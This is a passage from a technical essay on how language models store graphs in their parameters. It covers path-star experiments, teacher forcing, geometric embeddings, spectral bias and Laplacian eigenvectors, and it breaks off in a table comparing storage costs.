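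Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 model and Mamba. The models fitted their training examples, but on new graphs with d paths they found the right one only about 1/d of the time (50% for two paths and 10% for ten), no better than picking a path at random. To check that the models didn't just need more training, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the ones that needed less compute for as many as 500 epochs (passes through the training data).

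Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the failure to teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing a model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. When the model learns to predict a2, it can already see a1, so it only has to find the link in the prompt that starts at a1 and copy the node at the other end. It can get a3 from a2 in the same way, without using the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

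The copying rule gives the right token whenever the previous token is right, but it interferes with the rest of training. If the model had to predict a2 and a3 from the prompt alone, its errors on them would push it towards tracing the path back from the goal. Once it can copy them, those errors disappear and no longer contribute to the gradient. The model must then learn to predict a1 without help from the rest of the path. It fails, and on a new graph it guesses a first node and follows that path to the end.

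To test for copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave trained models a random neighbour of the root as if it were the correct first node. On almost all the graphs, the models followed the path from that node to its end nearly every time, wherever the goal was. Their accuracy at predicting the first node was about 1/d.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also changed the training to remove each obstacle. They replaced the earlier answer tokens with uninformative ones, which made copying impossible. On most graphs, the models then couldn't even fit the training data, but on some easier ones they learned the task and solved new examples. They learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as expected if they were working backwards. When Bachmann and Nagarajan instead asked for the path in reverse order, from leaf to root, even models trained from scratch succeeded.

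The success with reversed paths shows that the architectures can represent and learn the backward method. The evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure is less complete, because removing it helped only on some graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes this explanation as a hypothesis and notes that the models fail even with two paths of length five.

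### With the graph in the parameters

Noroozizadeh and colleagues turned this into an in-weights task. They used one fixed and very large graph for each experiment, and the prompt no longer contained any links. Training combined two kinds of examples:

1. In edge memorisation, the model learned every link in the graph, in both directions.
2. In path-finding, the model received a leaf and had to write out the whole path from the root to that leaf. These examples covered only 75% of the leaves.

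The test used the other 25% of the leaves. The model had seen every link on the paths to these leaves, but never one of the paths as a whole. (The path-finding prompts also contained some filler tokens, which gave the model extra computation before it answered.)

In the small graph above, the model would memorise all nine links and train on the paths to a3 and b3. It would then be given c3 and have to produce the path R, c1, c2, c3. A graph this small makes a poor test, since c1 is the only first node not on a trained path and the model could find it by elimination. With 10,000 paths, ruling out the trained ones still leaves 2,500 candidates.

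Noroozizadeh and colleagues say in one passage that their graphs have up to 10⁴ nodes, and in others up to 5 × 10⁴. In their appendix, they define a path's length ℓ to include the root, so a graph with d paths has d(ℓ − 1) + 1 nodes. Therefore 10⁴ is the number of paths, and 5 × 10⁴ is the number of nodes in the middle row of this table.

| Paths | Path length ℓ, counting the root | Nodes in the graph | Links from leaf back to first node | Chance of guessing the first node |
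|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 20,001 | 3 | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 50,001 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90,001 | 8 | 0.01% |

The same convention makes the task slightly shorter than it sounds. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe composing up to ten steps, but on their longest paths the leaf is eight links from the first node after the root.

With the graph stored in their parameters, both the transformer and Mamba reached accuracies of up to 100% on unseen paths, choosing among thousands. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the results across the three graphs as perfect or highly non-trivial, so not every graph gave a perfect score. But when they put the graph in the prompt, as in the original task, they found the same chance-level performance that Bachmann and Nagarajan had, on graphs with as few as two paths.

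### Training on the first node alone

One possible reason for the success is that copying is harder when the links aren't in the prompt. To get a2 from a1, the model has to recall the link from its parameters. If it is slow to learn this, its errors on the later nodes last longer and could still push it towards the backward method.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for signs of working backwards in the order in which the models learned the nodes of a path. A model that works backwards should learn the nodes nearest the leaf first, as happened in the original task without copying. In the in-weights task, neither the transformer nor Mamba learned the nodes in any particular order.

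This evidence is indirect, so they also removed the later nodes from path-finding training. They still had the model memorise all the links, but for 75% of the leaves they now trained it to predict only the first node after the root. In the small graph, the model would train on a3 → a1 and b3 → b1 and be tested on c3 → c1. The training penalty no longer depended on whether the model could predict a2 or b2 as part of a path.

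Both architectures still learned the task, reaching up to 100% accuracy on unseen leaves in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They therefore didn't need to learn from errors on the later nodes. When the graph was given in the prompt instead, the same training on the first node alone failed even on small graphs.

### Why a lookup table should fail

Suppose that the model has stored the links as a lookup table. The table leads from a3 back to a2 and from a2 back to a1, but it has no entry for a3 and a1. To find a1, the model must look up a3, take the result and look that up too. Write P for the step from a node to its predecessor, the next node towards the root. Then

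a1 = P(P(a3)).

On the longest paths in the experiment, the model would have to apply P eight times, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues call an ℓ-fold composition. Each forward pass that fits a single link requires only one lookup.

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why such a chain should be hard to learn from its final output. Suppose the network can perform one of ten operations at each step, and only one of them goes back exactly one link. There are 100 sequences of two operations and 100 million of eight. If seven of the eight operations are right and the other leads to an unrelated node, the final answer will usually be as wrong as if all eight had been wrong. Almost every sequence then has the same penalty, so gradient descent has no signal to follow towards the right one.

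With feedback at every step, the network could work out the eight operations one at a time, trying at most 80 possibilities instead of 100 million. Chain-of-thought training provides this feedback because the model has to write out the intermediate nodes before the answer. A curriculum that starts with short paths can help in a similar way. The model has neither chain-of-thought training nor such a curriculum in the first-node task.

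Bachmann and Nagarajan state the argument as a proposition. Suppose a task requires a sequence of l operations from a set C, and a single wrong operation completely changes the tokens used for training. Then, under further assumptions about how the learner searches, learning time grows at least in proportion to |C|^l, where |C| is the number of operations in the set.

The exponential difficulty of the in-weights task is an intuition, supported by related theorems and by experiments in which networks fail to learn compositions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave a proof to future work. The earlier results mostly concern information in the prompt, whereas here the network memorises the links while it learns to find paths. Training also adjusts millions of continuous numbers rather than picking operations from a list, and some of those adjustments might make a correct composition easier to reach.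 The argument gives good reason to expect a lookup table to fail, but whether a real transformer fails in this way has to be tested.

### The same task with frozen embeddings

Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token embeddings of their 12-layer transformer, so that training could change everything else but could not move the nodes of a path closer together. To succeed, the network would have had to build a geometry in a later layer or learn to chain its lookups. It still had not learned the path-star task after 50,000 epochs and a search over the same range of training settings. With trainable embeddings, accuracy started rising after a couple of thousand epochs.

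This is the most direct evidence that path-finding depends on the arrangement of the embeddings, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues call it preliminary. Freezing the embeddings also removes between about a quarter and a half of the trainable parameters, for the sizes in the table above and assuming standard transformer layers. Adding or widening layers while keeping the embeddings frozen would show whether that loss matters. Another useful test would be to freeze embeddings that already have the right arrangement. If the network then succeeded, the cause would be the arrangement rather than the freedom to change it.

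*Geometric Memory*, an informal and unreviewed reproduction, gives mixed support. In one experiment on small graphs, networks predicted the first node with 100% accuracy when their embeddings were trainable and 33% when they were frozen, but neither kind produced any complete path correctly. In another experiment, accuracy was about 60%, compared with close to 100% in the original. A run with 1,000 paths was cancelled after 1,231 epochs, with accuracy at 100% on its training examples and 0% on the test. That run is weak evidence against the original finding, since the original networks also needed longer than this to improve.

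### One comparison instead of many lookups

The task becomes much easier if all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings. The model can then choose the neighbour of the root whose embedding is most similar to the leaf's. This takes one comparison per neighbour, however long the path is, and a transformer can make all the comparisons at once when it computes its logits.

The small graph needs only four coordinates for this. The first three stand for the paths a, b and c, and the fourth is 1 for nodes next to the root and 0 for all others. So a1 is (1,0,0,1), while a2 and a3 are both (1,0,0,0). Telling a2 and a3 apart would take more coordinates, but the choice at the root doesn't require that. Given a3, the model adds 1 to the fourth coordinate to get (1,0,0,1), then takes the dot product of this vector with every node's embedding.

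| Node | Embedding | Score given the leaf a3 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1,0,0,1) | 2 |
| a2, a3 | (1,0,0,0) | 1 |
| b1 | (0,1,0,1) | 1 |
| c1 | (0,0,1,1) | 1 |
| b2, b3 | (0,1,0,0) | 0 |
| c2, c3 | (0,0,1,0) | 0 |

The correct node, a1, scores highest. If each path had ten nodes instead of three, the additional nodes on path a would also score 1, and a1 would still score highest.

This example also shows what the model could learn from the 75% of paths it trains on. For a3 and b3, it has to learn to add 1 to the fourth coordinate. The same addition works for c3 if c3 and c1 already have similar embeddings. So the model can learn a general way to use the arrangement from the path-finding examples, but it has to learn the positions of the nodes on an unseen path from that path's links.

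A real model with 384-dimensional embeddings can't give each of 10,000 paths its own coordinate, but random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular. Two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 in magnitude, so thousands of paths can have directions that are easy to tell apart.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this clustering in the trained transformer. They compared the embedding of each path's leaf with the embedding of every path's first node and plotted the results as a heatmap, with leaves in the rows and first nodes in the columns. The heatmap had a clear diagonal, meaning that a leaf was closer to the first node of its own path than to those of other paths. Mamba showed the same pattern, including on paths held out from path-finding. A transformer trained on links alone showed a fainter diagonal.

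A purely local geometry would not produce this diagonal, because the leaf and the first node are at least three links apart in all three graphs. Training on the first node alone also brought the intermediate nodes into the arrangement, although they never appeared in a path-finding example.

To show that the models use this clustering, one would have to intervene on it, for example by moving a3 into the cluster of path b and seeing whether the model now answers b1.

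### Earlier work with overlapping paths

An earlier experiment comes closer to showing how a transformer uses such an arrangement, though on an easier task. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on paths through a single fixed graph with one-way links. Each example listed a goal, a start, and then the nodes on a path between them. They tested the models on pairs of start and goal that were absent from training.

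Khona and colleagues then reduced the model to a single attention layer and found that it attended mainly to the goal and the current node. This suggested a simple rule, which adds a vector for the goal to a vector for the current node and moves to the node whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum. On 500 unseen pairs, the rule was right 99.8% of the time and the full model 99.6%. The rule and the model produced identical paths more than 75% of the time.

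The dot product between the goal's vector and another node's embedding also tended to fall as the distance between the two nodes grew. The model could therefore reach the goal by repeatedly moving to a linked node closer to it. A rule based on these vectors almost completely reproduces the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence about how the model works than a heatmap alone.

But the model had several kinds of help that the path-star task removes. The training paths had different lengths, so it could learn the short ones first. It also received feedback on every node in a path. And the paths overlapped, so a model that had seen p–q–r and q–r–s could join them into p–q–r–s. Khona and colleagues found that writing out the intermediate nodes helped most when the training paths were short compared with the test paths, and they suggest that the model was joining familiar pieces.

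In a path-star graph, all paths have the same length and share only the root, so a model can't construct an unseen path by joining pieces of trained ones. The version where the model predicts only the first node also removes the feedback along the way. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, earlier successes without written intermediate steps were on graphs of 200 or fewer items or on questions that needed only two facts.

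They also tried a tree-star graph, in which every node between the root and the leaves has two children, so the model can take a wrong turn at each step. For the test set, they held out either individual leaves, so that an unseen path could share most of its nodes with a trained one, or whole branches from the root, so that it could share only the root.

The transformer did better than chance with both divisions, but the task was much harder when whole branches were held out. Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the lack of overlap. They define chance as one divided by the number of leaves, which is low for a large tree. A model that chose the right branch at the root and guessed at every later fork would easily score above it.

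## How can links between neighbours yield information about distant items?

In the path-star experiments, the embedding of a leaf ended up close to the embedding of a node up to eight links away, even on paths where the model had trained only on single links. The model could only have related the two nodes by combining those links. Graph theory has a standard way of combining links, which starts by writing them as a matrix.

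The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 everywhere else. M stands for the matrix here because its usual symbol, A, is already an item in the chain.

```
      A  B  C  D  E
  A   0  1  0  0  0
  B   1  0  1  0  0
  C   0  1  0  1  0
  D   0  0  1  0  1
  E   0  0  0  1  0
```

Multiplying M by itself joins links end to end. To get the entry of M² for A and C, we multiply each possible middle node's entry with A by its entry with C, then add up the results. Only B has a link to both, so the entry is 1, the number of two-step routes from A to C. Similarly, M³ counts three-step routes, M⁴ counts four-step routes, and so on.

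These routes can double back, and in this chain an even number of steps from A never ends at B or D. Linking every node to itself, which puts a 1 in each diagonal entry, removes this restriction because a route can then stay at a node for a step. The fourth power of the new matrix gives the number of four-step routes from A, which is 12 to B, 9 to C, 4 to D and 1 to E. These counts fall with distance, even though A's entries with C, D and E in the original matrix were all 0.

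### A few patterns dominate the powers

Multiplying M by a list of numbers, one per node, replaces each node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. Take the list 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 for A to E. A's only neighbour, B, has a 1, so A gets 1. B gets 1 + 0 = 1, C gets 1 − 1 = 0, and D and E each get −1, so the list is unchanged.

A list that a matrix only rescales is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue, which is 1 here. The chain has five eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1.73, 1, 0, −1 and −1.73. Adding the self-links raises every eigenvalue by 1 and does not change the eigenvectors.

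Raising a matrix to the fourth power raises each eigenvalue to the fourth power. With self-links, the five eigenvalues become about 56, 16, 1, 0 and 0.3, so two patterns account for almost everything in the table of four-step routes. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue peaks at C and falls towards both ends. The other is the list above, which separates A and B from D and E. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the global information in their models' embeddings to leading eigenvectors like these. A model that keeps only these patterns still keeps most of the information about long routes.

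### The Laplacian and the Fiedler vector

Neither of the two leading patterns puts all five items in order, since one is symmetrical and the other gives A and B the same value. A related matrix, the graph Laplacian, puts them in order in a single pattern. The Laplacian is D − M, where D has each node's number of links on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If x gives each node a value, xᵀ(D − M)x is the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the linked nodes' values. A pattern with a small eigenvalue therefore changes little from neighbour to neighbour.

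The smoothest pattern gives every node the same number. Its eigenvalue is 0 and it contains no information. The next smoothest is the Fiedler vector, which for the chain is proportional to

0.951, 0.588, 0, −0.588, −0.951.

These values are the cosines of 18, 54, 90, 126 and 162 degrees. In an appendix, *Stabilizing Transformer Training Through Consensus* (2026) derives the eigenvectors of a ring, which are cosine waves, and compares a chain of N nodes with a ring of 2N. The five-node chain A–E corresponds to a ring of ten folded flat. The eigenvalue is 0.382. At B, 2 × 0.588 − 0.951 − 0 = 0.225, which matches 0.382 × 0.588.

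If a model used this vector as a one-number embedding, A's scores would be the products of its entry with the others.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link with A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Product of Fiedler entries with A | 0.559 | 0 | −0.559 | −0.904 |

The products fall steadily with distance, although the calculation used only the four links. Each entry of the Fiedler vector depends on its neighbours' entries, which depend in turn on their own neighbours' entries, so A's position depends on E's.

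Simple averaging produces this pattern. Suppose that every node starts with a random number and, in each round, moves that number towards each neighbour's by a quarter of the difference. After ten rounds, the constant part is unchanged, the Fiedler part has shrunk to 37% of its initial size, the next pattern has shrunk to 1.4%, and the other two are almost zero. Apart from the constant, the remaining values order the whole chain, even though each node responded only to its neighbours.

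The outer gaps here are narrower than the inner ones (0.36 against 0.59), whereas Singh's ranking transformer had wider gaps at the ends. The map task pulls neighbours together instead of pushing them apart until they can be distinguished, as ranking does.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues use a variant of the Laplacian that divides each link by the number of links a node has and then averages over the two directions. The change matters little for large graphs whose nodes have similar numbers of links, but on the five-item chain the corresponding pattern is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1. A and B are tied again, so distinguishing them requires a second coordinate.

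### Keeping some patterns or all of them

A matrix like M is the sum of contributions from its patterns. When each pattern is scaled to length one, its contribution to the score of two nodes is its eigenvalue times the product of the two nodes' numbers in that pattern. A full-rank factorisation keeps all the patterns, while a low-rank one keeps only some.

| Patterns kept | A with B | A with C | A with D | A with E | B with itself |
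|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two with positive eigenvalues | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.68 |
| All five | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When all five patterns are included, the scores reproduce only the links between neighbours, because the finer patterns exactly cancel what the coarse ones add to the scores of distant pairs. Only a probe could then recover the coarse patterns. Global information appears in the outputs only when something removes or weakens the finer patterns. Training tends to favour the leading patterns, which is called spectral bias, but the cause of this tendency is hard to explain.

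### A model with nothing between its embeddings

Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied this in a model that has only embeddings. Its score for node v following node u is the dot product of their embeddings, with no matrix between them that could store a table of links. Each node has the same embedding as input and as output, which is called weight tying. The model is a simple form of Node2Vec, a method for embedding the nodes of a graph. Node2Vec normally trains on nodes reached by random walks, so its data include relations over several steps, but they trained this version only on direct links.

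This design rules out the usual lookup table. If there are as many dimensions as links, it still allows the purely local arrangement described earlier, in which each link has its own coordinate.

The training objective was the usual one for language models, known as cross-entropy. Write V for the table of embeddings, with one row per node, and η for the learning rate. Each step of gradient descent changes V by

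ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹M − P) + (D⁻¹M − P)ᵀ.

D⁻¹M contains the correct probabilities, split equally among each node's neighbours, and P contains the model's current probabilities. A node's embedding therefore moves towards nodes the model gives too little probability and away from those it gives too much.

Suppose the random starting embeddings are long and nearly perpendicular. Each node then predicts itself almost with certainty, and C is close to the negative of the Laplacian. The first steps resemble the averaging above, in which every pattern shrinks but the finest shrink fastest. As the embeddings become more alike, P changes and the eigenvalues of C rise towards zero. Those of the leading patterns reach zero first, so these patterns stop shrinking while the others continue to fade. (If the embeddings start near zero instead, P is almost uniform, and C makes the large-scale patterns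 grow and the finest ones shrink. The route is different but favours the same patterns.)

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained this model for 2,000 steps on four small graphs: a path-star graph with four paths, a four-by-four grid, a ring of 15 nodes and an irregular graph in two pieces. They used no regularisation, and the embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of nodes in any of the graphs. The model still settled on a few leading patterns, and on the ring and the grid it used only two dimensions.

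Noroozizadeh and colleagues prove the formula for ΔV, but most of the rest is observation supported by informal arguments. The explanation works only if the patterns stay separate during training, although P comes from a nonlinear formula that could mix them. They found that the patterns hardly mixed and then assumed this, without offering even an intuitive proof. Other steps assume that all nodes have similar numbers of links and embeddings of equal length. The paper leaves open exactly what the model converges to, and why.

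### The ring, worked out

If the nodes in the ring of 15 are placed 24 degrees apart on a circle, then by symmetry training can change only the radius. The update is zero when the radius is about 2.5, so training stops there. At that radius, the model gives a 24% probability to each of a node's two neighbours, 5% to each node two steps away, and 40% to the node itself.

C is not zero here, and it never can be, because that would require every node to give itself a probability of exactly zero. Training stops because C has an eigenvalue of zero for the two patterns that make up the circle. For the next pair of patterns the eigenvalue is −0.06, and it is lower still for the finer ones, so a small amount of any of them in an unused dimension would fade. (A component shared equally by all nodes has no effect, since it raises all the scores alike.)

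This circle is also the best fit to the ring that any weight-tied model of this kind can achieve, however many dimensions it has. The penalty depends on the embeddings only through their dot products, and it is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of those products. A point where the update is zero and no unused pattern would grow is therefore the minimum. The local arrangement, with one coordinate per link, gives each neighbour at most 11%.

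Links between neighbours can yield information about distant items because the model also scores each node against itself. The dot product of an embedding with itself is never negative and grows as the embedding gets longer, so the model can't raise the scores of a node's neighbours without also raising the node's score with itself. The best it can do is place the neighbours' embeddings close to the node's. Their own neighbours then have to be close to them as well, which spreads the arrangement around the ring.

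Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the spectral bias as arising without explicit pressures, by which they mean regularisation, training on longer routes and limits on the number of dimensions. That is accurate, and the ring calculation agrees with what they saw. But weight tying also acts as a pressure here. On the ring, the global arrangement fits better than the local one, so gradient descent isn't choosing between equally good arrangements. In a transformer, other layers can suppress the self-match, so this reason for favouring the global arrangement may not apply. Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a two-layer analysis doesn't show how geometry competes with lookup in deeper models.

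### Earlier theories of embeddings

Word2vec learns word embeddings by predicting which words occur near each other. Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that it implicitly factorises a matrix of words and their contexts. Each entry is the pair's pointwise mutual information, shifted by a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance.

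If the embeddings have enough dimensions, their dot products can match this matrix completely. In this full-rank case, the outputs reproduce only the co-occurrences. In practice, there are far fewer dimensions than words, and Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine what the model then keeps. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) added that, for small embeddings, the word2vec objective reduces approximately to a spectral method, which finds leading eigenvectors or similar patterns.

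A separate line of theory describes the order in which a network learns the patterns. Saxe and colleagues (2014 and 2019) solved the equations that describe how linear networks with a hidden layer learn. Their method splits these interdependent equations into separate one-dimensional ones, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains. The network then learns the strongest pattern first. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), the exact solution for two layers requires a squared-error penalty, perpendicular inputs and small enough initial weights. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) extends the result to a broader class of models, in which each pattern follows its own S-shaped learning curve if the network starts aligned with the patterns.

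When trained with squared error, a network with separate input and output weights eventually learns all the patterns, and the global information disappears from its outputs. The outputs keep this information only if training stops early or the hidden layer is restricted.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, brought the two lines together. They replaced the word2vec penalty with an approximation that holds for small dot products. With suitable weights on the word pairs, training then becomes a squared-error fit to a single matrix, and one can solve the whole course of it. A pattern with eigenvalue λ and starting strength s² appears at about the time

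(1/λ) ln(λ/s²).

For the chain, with a starting strength of 0.0001, the pattern with eigenvalue 1.73 appears at a training time of about 5.6, and the pattern with eigenvalue 1 at about 9.2. A model stopped between these times would encode which items are central, but not which end they are nearer to. When Karkada and colleagues trained such models on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the results closely matched those of word2vec, and each leading direction corresponded to a recognisable topic.

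These models also tie their weights, but they need a small starting point and far fewer dimensions than words. The number of dimensions decides how many patterns survive. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that time works in opposite directions in the two cases. Longer training adds finer patterns under squared error and removes them under cross-entropy. (They warn that very long training under cross-entropy may make the model collapse towards the constant pattern.)

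On the ring, the patterns a model learns depend on the penalty. A weight-tied model with unlimited dimensions and a squared-error penalty would learn all seven patterns with positive eigenvalues. Under cross-entropy, it keeps the two patterns that form the circle, with or without the constant pattern.

Weight tying also affects whether the weights stop growing. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe earlier work on cross-entropy training with separate input and output embeddings, in which the weights kept growing and only their direction settled. Separate embeddings don't force each item to match itself, so training can always improve the fit by making them longer.

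In ordinary text, the leading patterns also run from coarse to fine. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examines names of organisms, using embeddings built from word co-occurrences. The first pattern is roughly constant, another separates plants from animals, and finer ones separate birds from fish or flowers from trees. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) finds something similar in a mathematical model where each word has a set of two-valued attributes. The leading patterns correspond to single attributes, and later ones to combinations of attributes. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from Karkada and colleagues' result that each principal component of the embeddings encodes one pattern of the co-occurrence matrix.

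Text is an easier case than a memorised graph, though, because related words share many contexts, so the co-occurrence counts already contain much of the large-scale structure. In a path-star graph, a leaf and the first node of its path never occur together in the data.

### When neighbours land far apart

In some trained networks, neighbours have very different positions along certain strong directions, while nodes two steps apart are close together. This looks like the opposite of a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the pattern zigzagging and trace it to negative eigenvalues.

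The chain has two such patterns. One, with eigenvalue −1.73, is proportional to 0.5, −0.87, 1, −0.87, 0.5, so its sign flips at every link. It divides the items into two groups, A, C and E in one and B and D in the other, and every link joins an item in one group to an item in the other.

Such patterns are useful because they correct a node's tendency to match itself. In the table of kept patterns above, the two positive ones give B a score of 0.68 with itself and 0.50 with A or C, so the model's top answer for B would be B. A zigzag pattern with a negative weight lowers every node's score with itself and raises its scores with its neighbours. Adding both zigzag patterns lowers B's score with itself to 0 and raises its score with A to 1.

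Whether a model can do this depends on its design. In the weight-tied two-layer model, each coordinate adds the product of two nodes' numbers to their score, so what it adds to a node's score with itself is a square and never negative. A model with separate input and output embeddings can store the pattern in one and its negative in the other, and a deeper model with tied weights can reverse the sign in a middle layer. Noroozizadeh and colleagues saw zigzags in both of these kinds of model, especially in deeper ones without weight decay, but not in the tied two-layer model.

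Adding a link from each node to itself removes the need for a correction, because matching a node to itself is now correct. It also raises every eigenvalue by 1, so the chain's strongest zigzag goes from −1.73 to −0.73 and its leading pattern from 1.73 to 2.73. To test this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network, with one layer between its embeddings, on the ring of 15 with and without self-links. With self-links, the zigzags largely disappeared and similarity decreased smoothly with distance around the ring.

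A zigzagging model has still stored the graph in its embeddings, even if a heatmap of similarities looks disordered.

### From two layers to a transformer

Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that a transformer has the same spectral bias as the two-layer model but also uses some lookup storage. They point out that both kinds of model arrange the same small graphs in similar ways, but the transformer's arrangements are less tidy. If the conjecture is right, changes to the architecture or training could make a transformer's memory more geometric.

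The pictures exaggerate the difference between the two models, because the two-layer model's show its leading eigenvectors while the transformer's were made with UMAP. The similarity heatmaps allow a fairer comparison, but they don't establish that the transformer is less tidy because of lookup storage. A transformer can also store zigzag patterns, which the tied two-layer model can't, and these would make a heatmap less tidy even without lookup storage.

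One can separate the two explanations by measuring how much of the embeddings lies along each eigenvector of the graph. Lookup storage over random embeddings would spread them about evenly across all the eigenvectors, while zigzags would concentrate them at the two ends of the spectrum. Noroozizadeh and colleagues measured this in the network with one middle layer, trained on the ring without self-links or regularisation. Its embeddings lay more along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues were largest in magnitude, both positive and negative, so at least in that network much of the untidiness came from zigzags.

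## Why is a lookup table not what the model ends up with?

A network with a layer between its embeddings can store a graph's links in that layer as a lookup table. In most of the experiments so far, the embeddings took on the shape of the graph, even though a table would also have fitted the data. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this the memorisation puzzle. They consider and reject four explanations: training on multi-hop questions forces the embeddings into this shape, the network has no room for a table, gradient descent has trouble finding the table, or the shape is more compact than a table. They say in their lay summary that they don't know the answer.

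### Training on multi-hop questions

Training a model to find paths could lead it to place the nodes of a path close together, but this may not fully explain the clustering in the path-star experiment. The path-finding examples there covered only 75% of the paths, and the nodes of the other paths clustered too.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then removed path-finding from training. The transformer's clustering became fainter but was still visible, and Mamba's was much stronger than the transformer's. On the small graphs, all the networks trained only on links. In the transformer trained on the ring, similarity still fell gradually towards the opposite side of the ring.

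They also took models that had memorised only the links and trained them to name the first node for some of the leaves. These models reached high accuracy on unseen paths. The second phase contained no links, so whatever related the leaf of an unseen path to its first node must have come from the first phase. The accuracy soon fell sharply, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute to the damage that fine-tuning often does to stored facts. The reported figure is the peak, which makes the result look better than it is, but chance accuracy is only 0.01% or 0.02%, so luck can't explain it.

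An arrangement can therefore form without multi-hop training. Multi-hop training probably still strengthens the arrangement in the transformer, since the clustering was clearer when training included path-finding. The informal reproduction *Geometric Memory* reports passing all five of its geometry checks, but it never completed a full-scale run.

### Too little room for a table

The large transformers seem to have had enough capacity to store a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a layer with at least m² parameters can store roughly m² facts over frozen embeddings of m numbers each. For the graph with 50,001 nodes, m was 384, which allows about 147,000 facts, more than the graph's 50,000 links, or 100,000 facts if each direction counts separately.

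This count leaves out the root, which has 10,000 correct answers. The model scores each node by taking the dot product of its embedding with a single list of 384 numbers. If the embeddings are random, almost certainly no list scores all 10,000 correct nodes above the other 40,000. A table over frozen random embeddings therefore can't store all of the root's links. One extra coordinate shared by the root's neighbours would fix this, like the fourth coordinate in the worked example of path-finding, so learning the root's links doesn't require the model to cluster the nodes of each path.

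Noroozizadeh and colleagues ran a more direct test on small graphs, with frozen embeddings and a single trainable layer. They kept the rest of the setup the same and counted a graph as memorised if the model's top d predictions for a node were always that node's d neighbours. A transformer layer, a Mamba layer and a linear layer each memorised all four graphs. The linear layer must have learned a lookup table, because nothing else in the network could change.

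Most of the tests with the linear layer used 512 numbers per embedding, far more than a graph of about 15 nodes needs. The lookup table also fitted with only 32 numbers per embedding for the small path-star and the grid, and 16 for the irregular graph, although training took longer. When the embeddings could change, however, these networks arranged them by the shape of the graph.

The arrangement also doesn't depend on explicit regularisation. On the ring of 15, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained without weight decay or dropout (which randomly disables parts of a network during training). Even when they edited the middle layer so that it couldn't mix the main directions of the embeddings, every node's neighbours outscored all other nodes by at least 7.87, so the embeddings held the graph.

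This is good evidence against the explanation that the model simply lacks the capacity for a lookup table. The small networks share their input and output embeddings, and in the model with no middle layer, this sharing itself pushed the embeddings towards a geometric arrangement. But a transformer with separate embeddings also arranged them by the graph, in the zigzag form, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

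### Trouble finding the table

Gradient descent can reach the lookup table very easily, so ease of reaching doesn't explain why the model ends up with an arrangement instead. Suppose the training objective simply rewards high scores for linked pairs. The derivative of a pair's score with respect to W, the matrix that stores the links, is the outer product of the two embeddings. The sum of these outer products over all the links is the lookup table, so a single step of gradient descent writes the whole table into W. With the usual cross-entropy objective, wide networks on the small graphs needed two steps to reach the table, while the arrangement took about a hundred or more.

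Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that this shortcut depends on the inputs being nearly perpendicular. Token embeddings start out that way because they are initialized randomly. But images in a classification task can be similar, so the entries of a table would interfere with each other.

The timing comparison used frozen embeddings for the table and trainable ones for the arrangement. It shows that a table is easy to learn, but not that a network with trainable embeddings learns one first and later replaces it. That distinction hardly matters for this explanation, because if ease of discovery decided the outcome, the network should have ended up with the table.

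The embeddings can also keep changing long after the model gets every link right, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the model assigns more probability to the correct answers. An explanation of the model's final state has to cover this later period too.

### A more compact arrangement

For sparse graphs, a map of the whole graph doesn't take less space than a list of its links, though one might expect it to. A path-star graph with 1,000 paths of ten links each has 10,000 links and 10,001 nodes. Identifying one node takes 14 bits, so a table that lists the inward neighbour of every node except the root takes 140,000 bits. Listing the links in both directions takes 280,000 bits.

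Embeddings with m coordinates require 10,001 × m numbers, or 3.8 million for m = 384. A fairer comparison uses as few coordinates as possible and stores each one at low precision.

| Way of storing the graph | Bits per node | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Table, each link once | 14 | 140,000 |
| Table, both directions | 28 | 280,000 |
| One coordinate for each path, with ten values | 4,000 | 40 million |
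| Ten coordinates, with ten values each | 40 | 400,000 |
| Ten yes-or-no coordinates for the path, one with ten values for the position | 14 | 140,000 |

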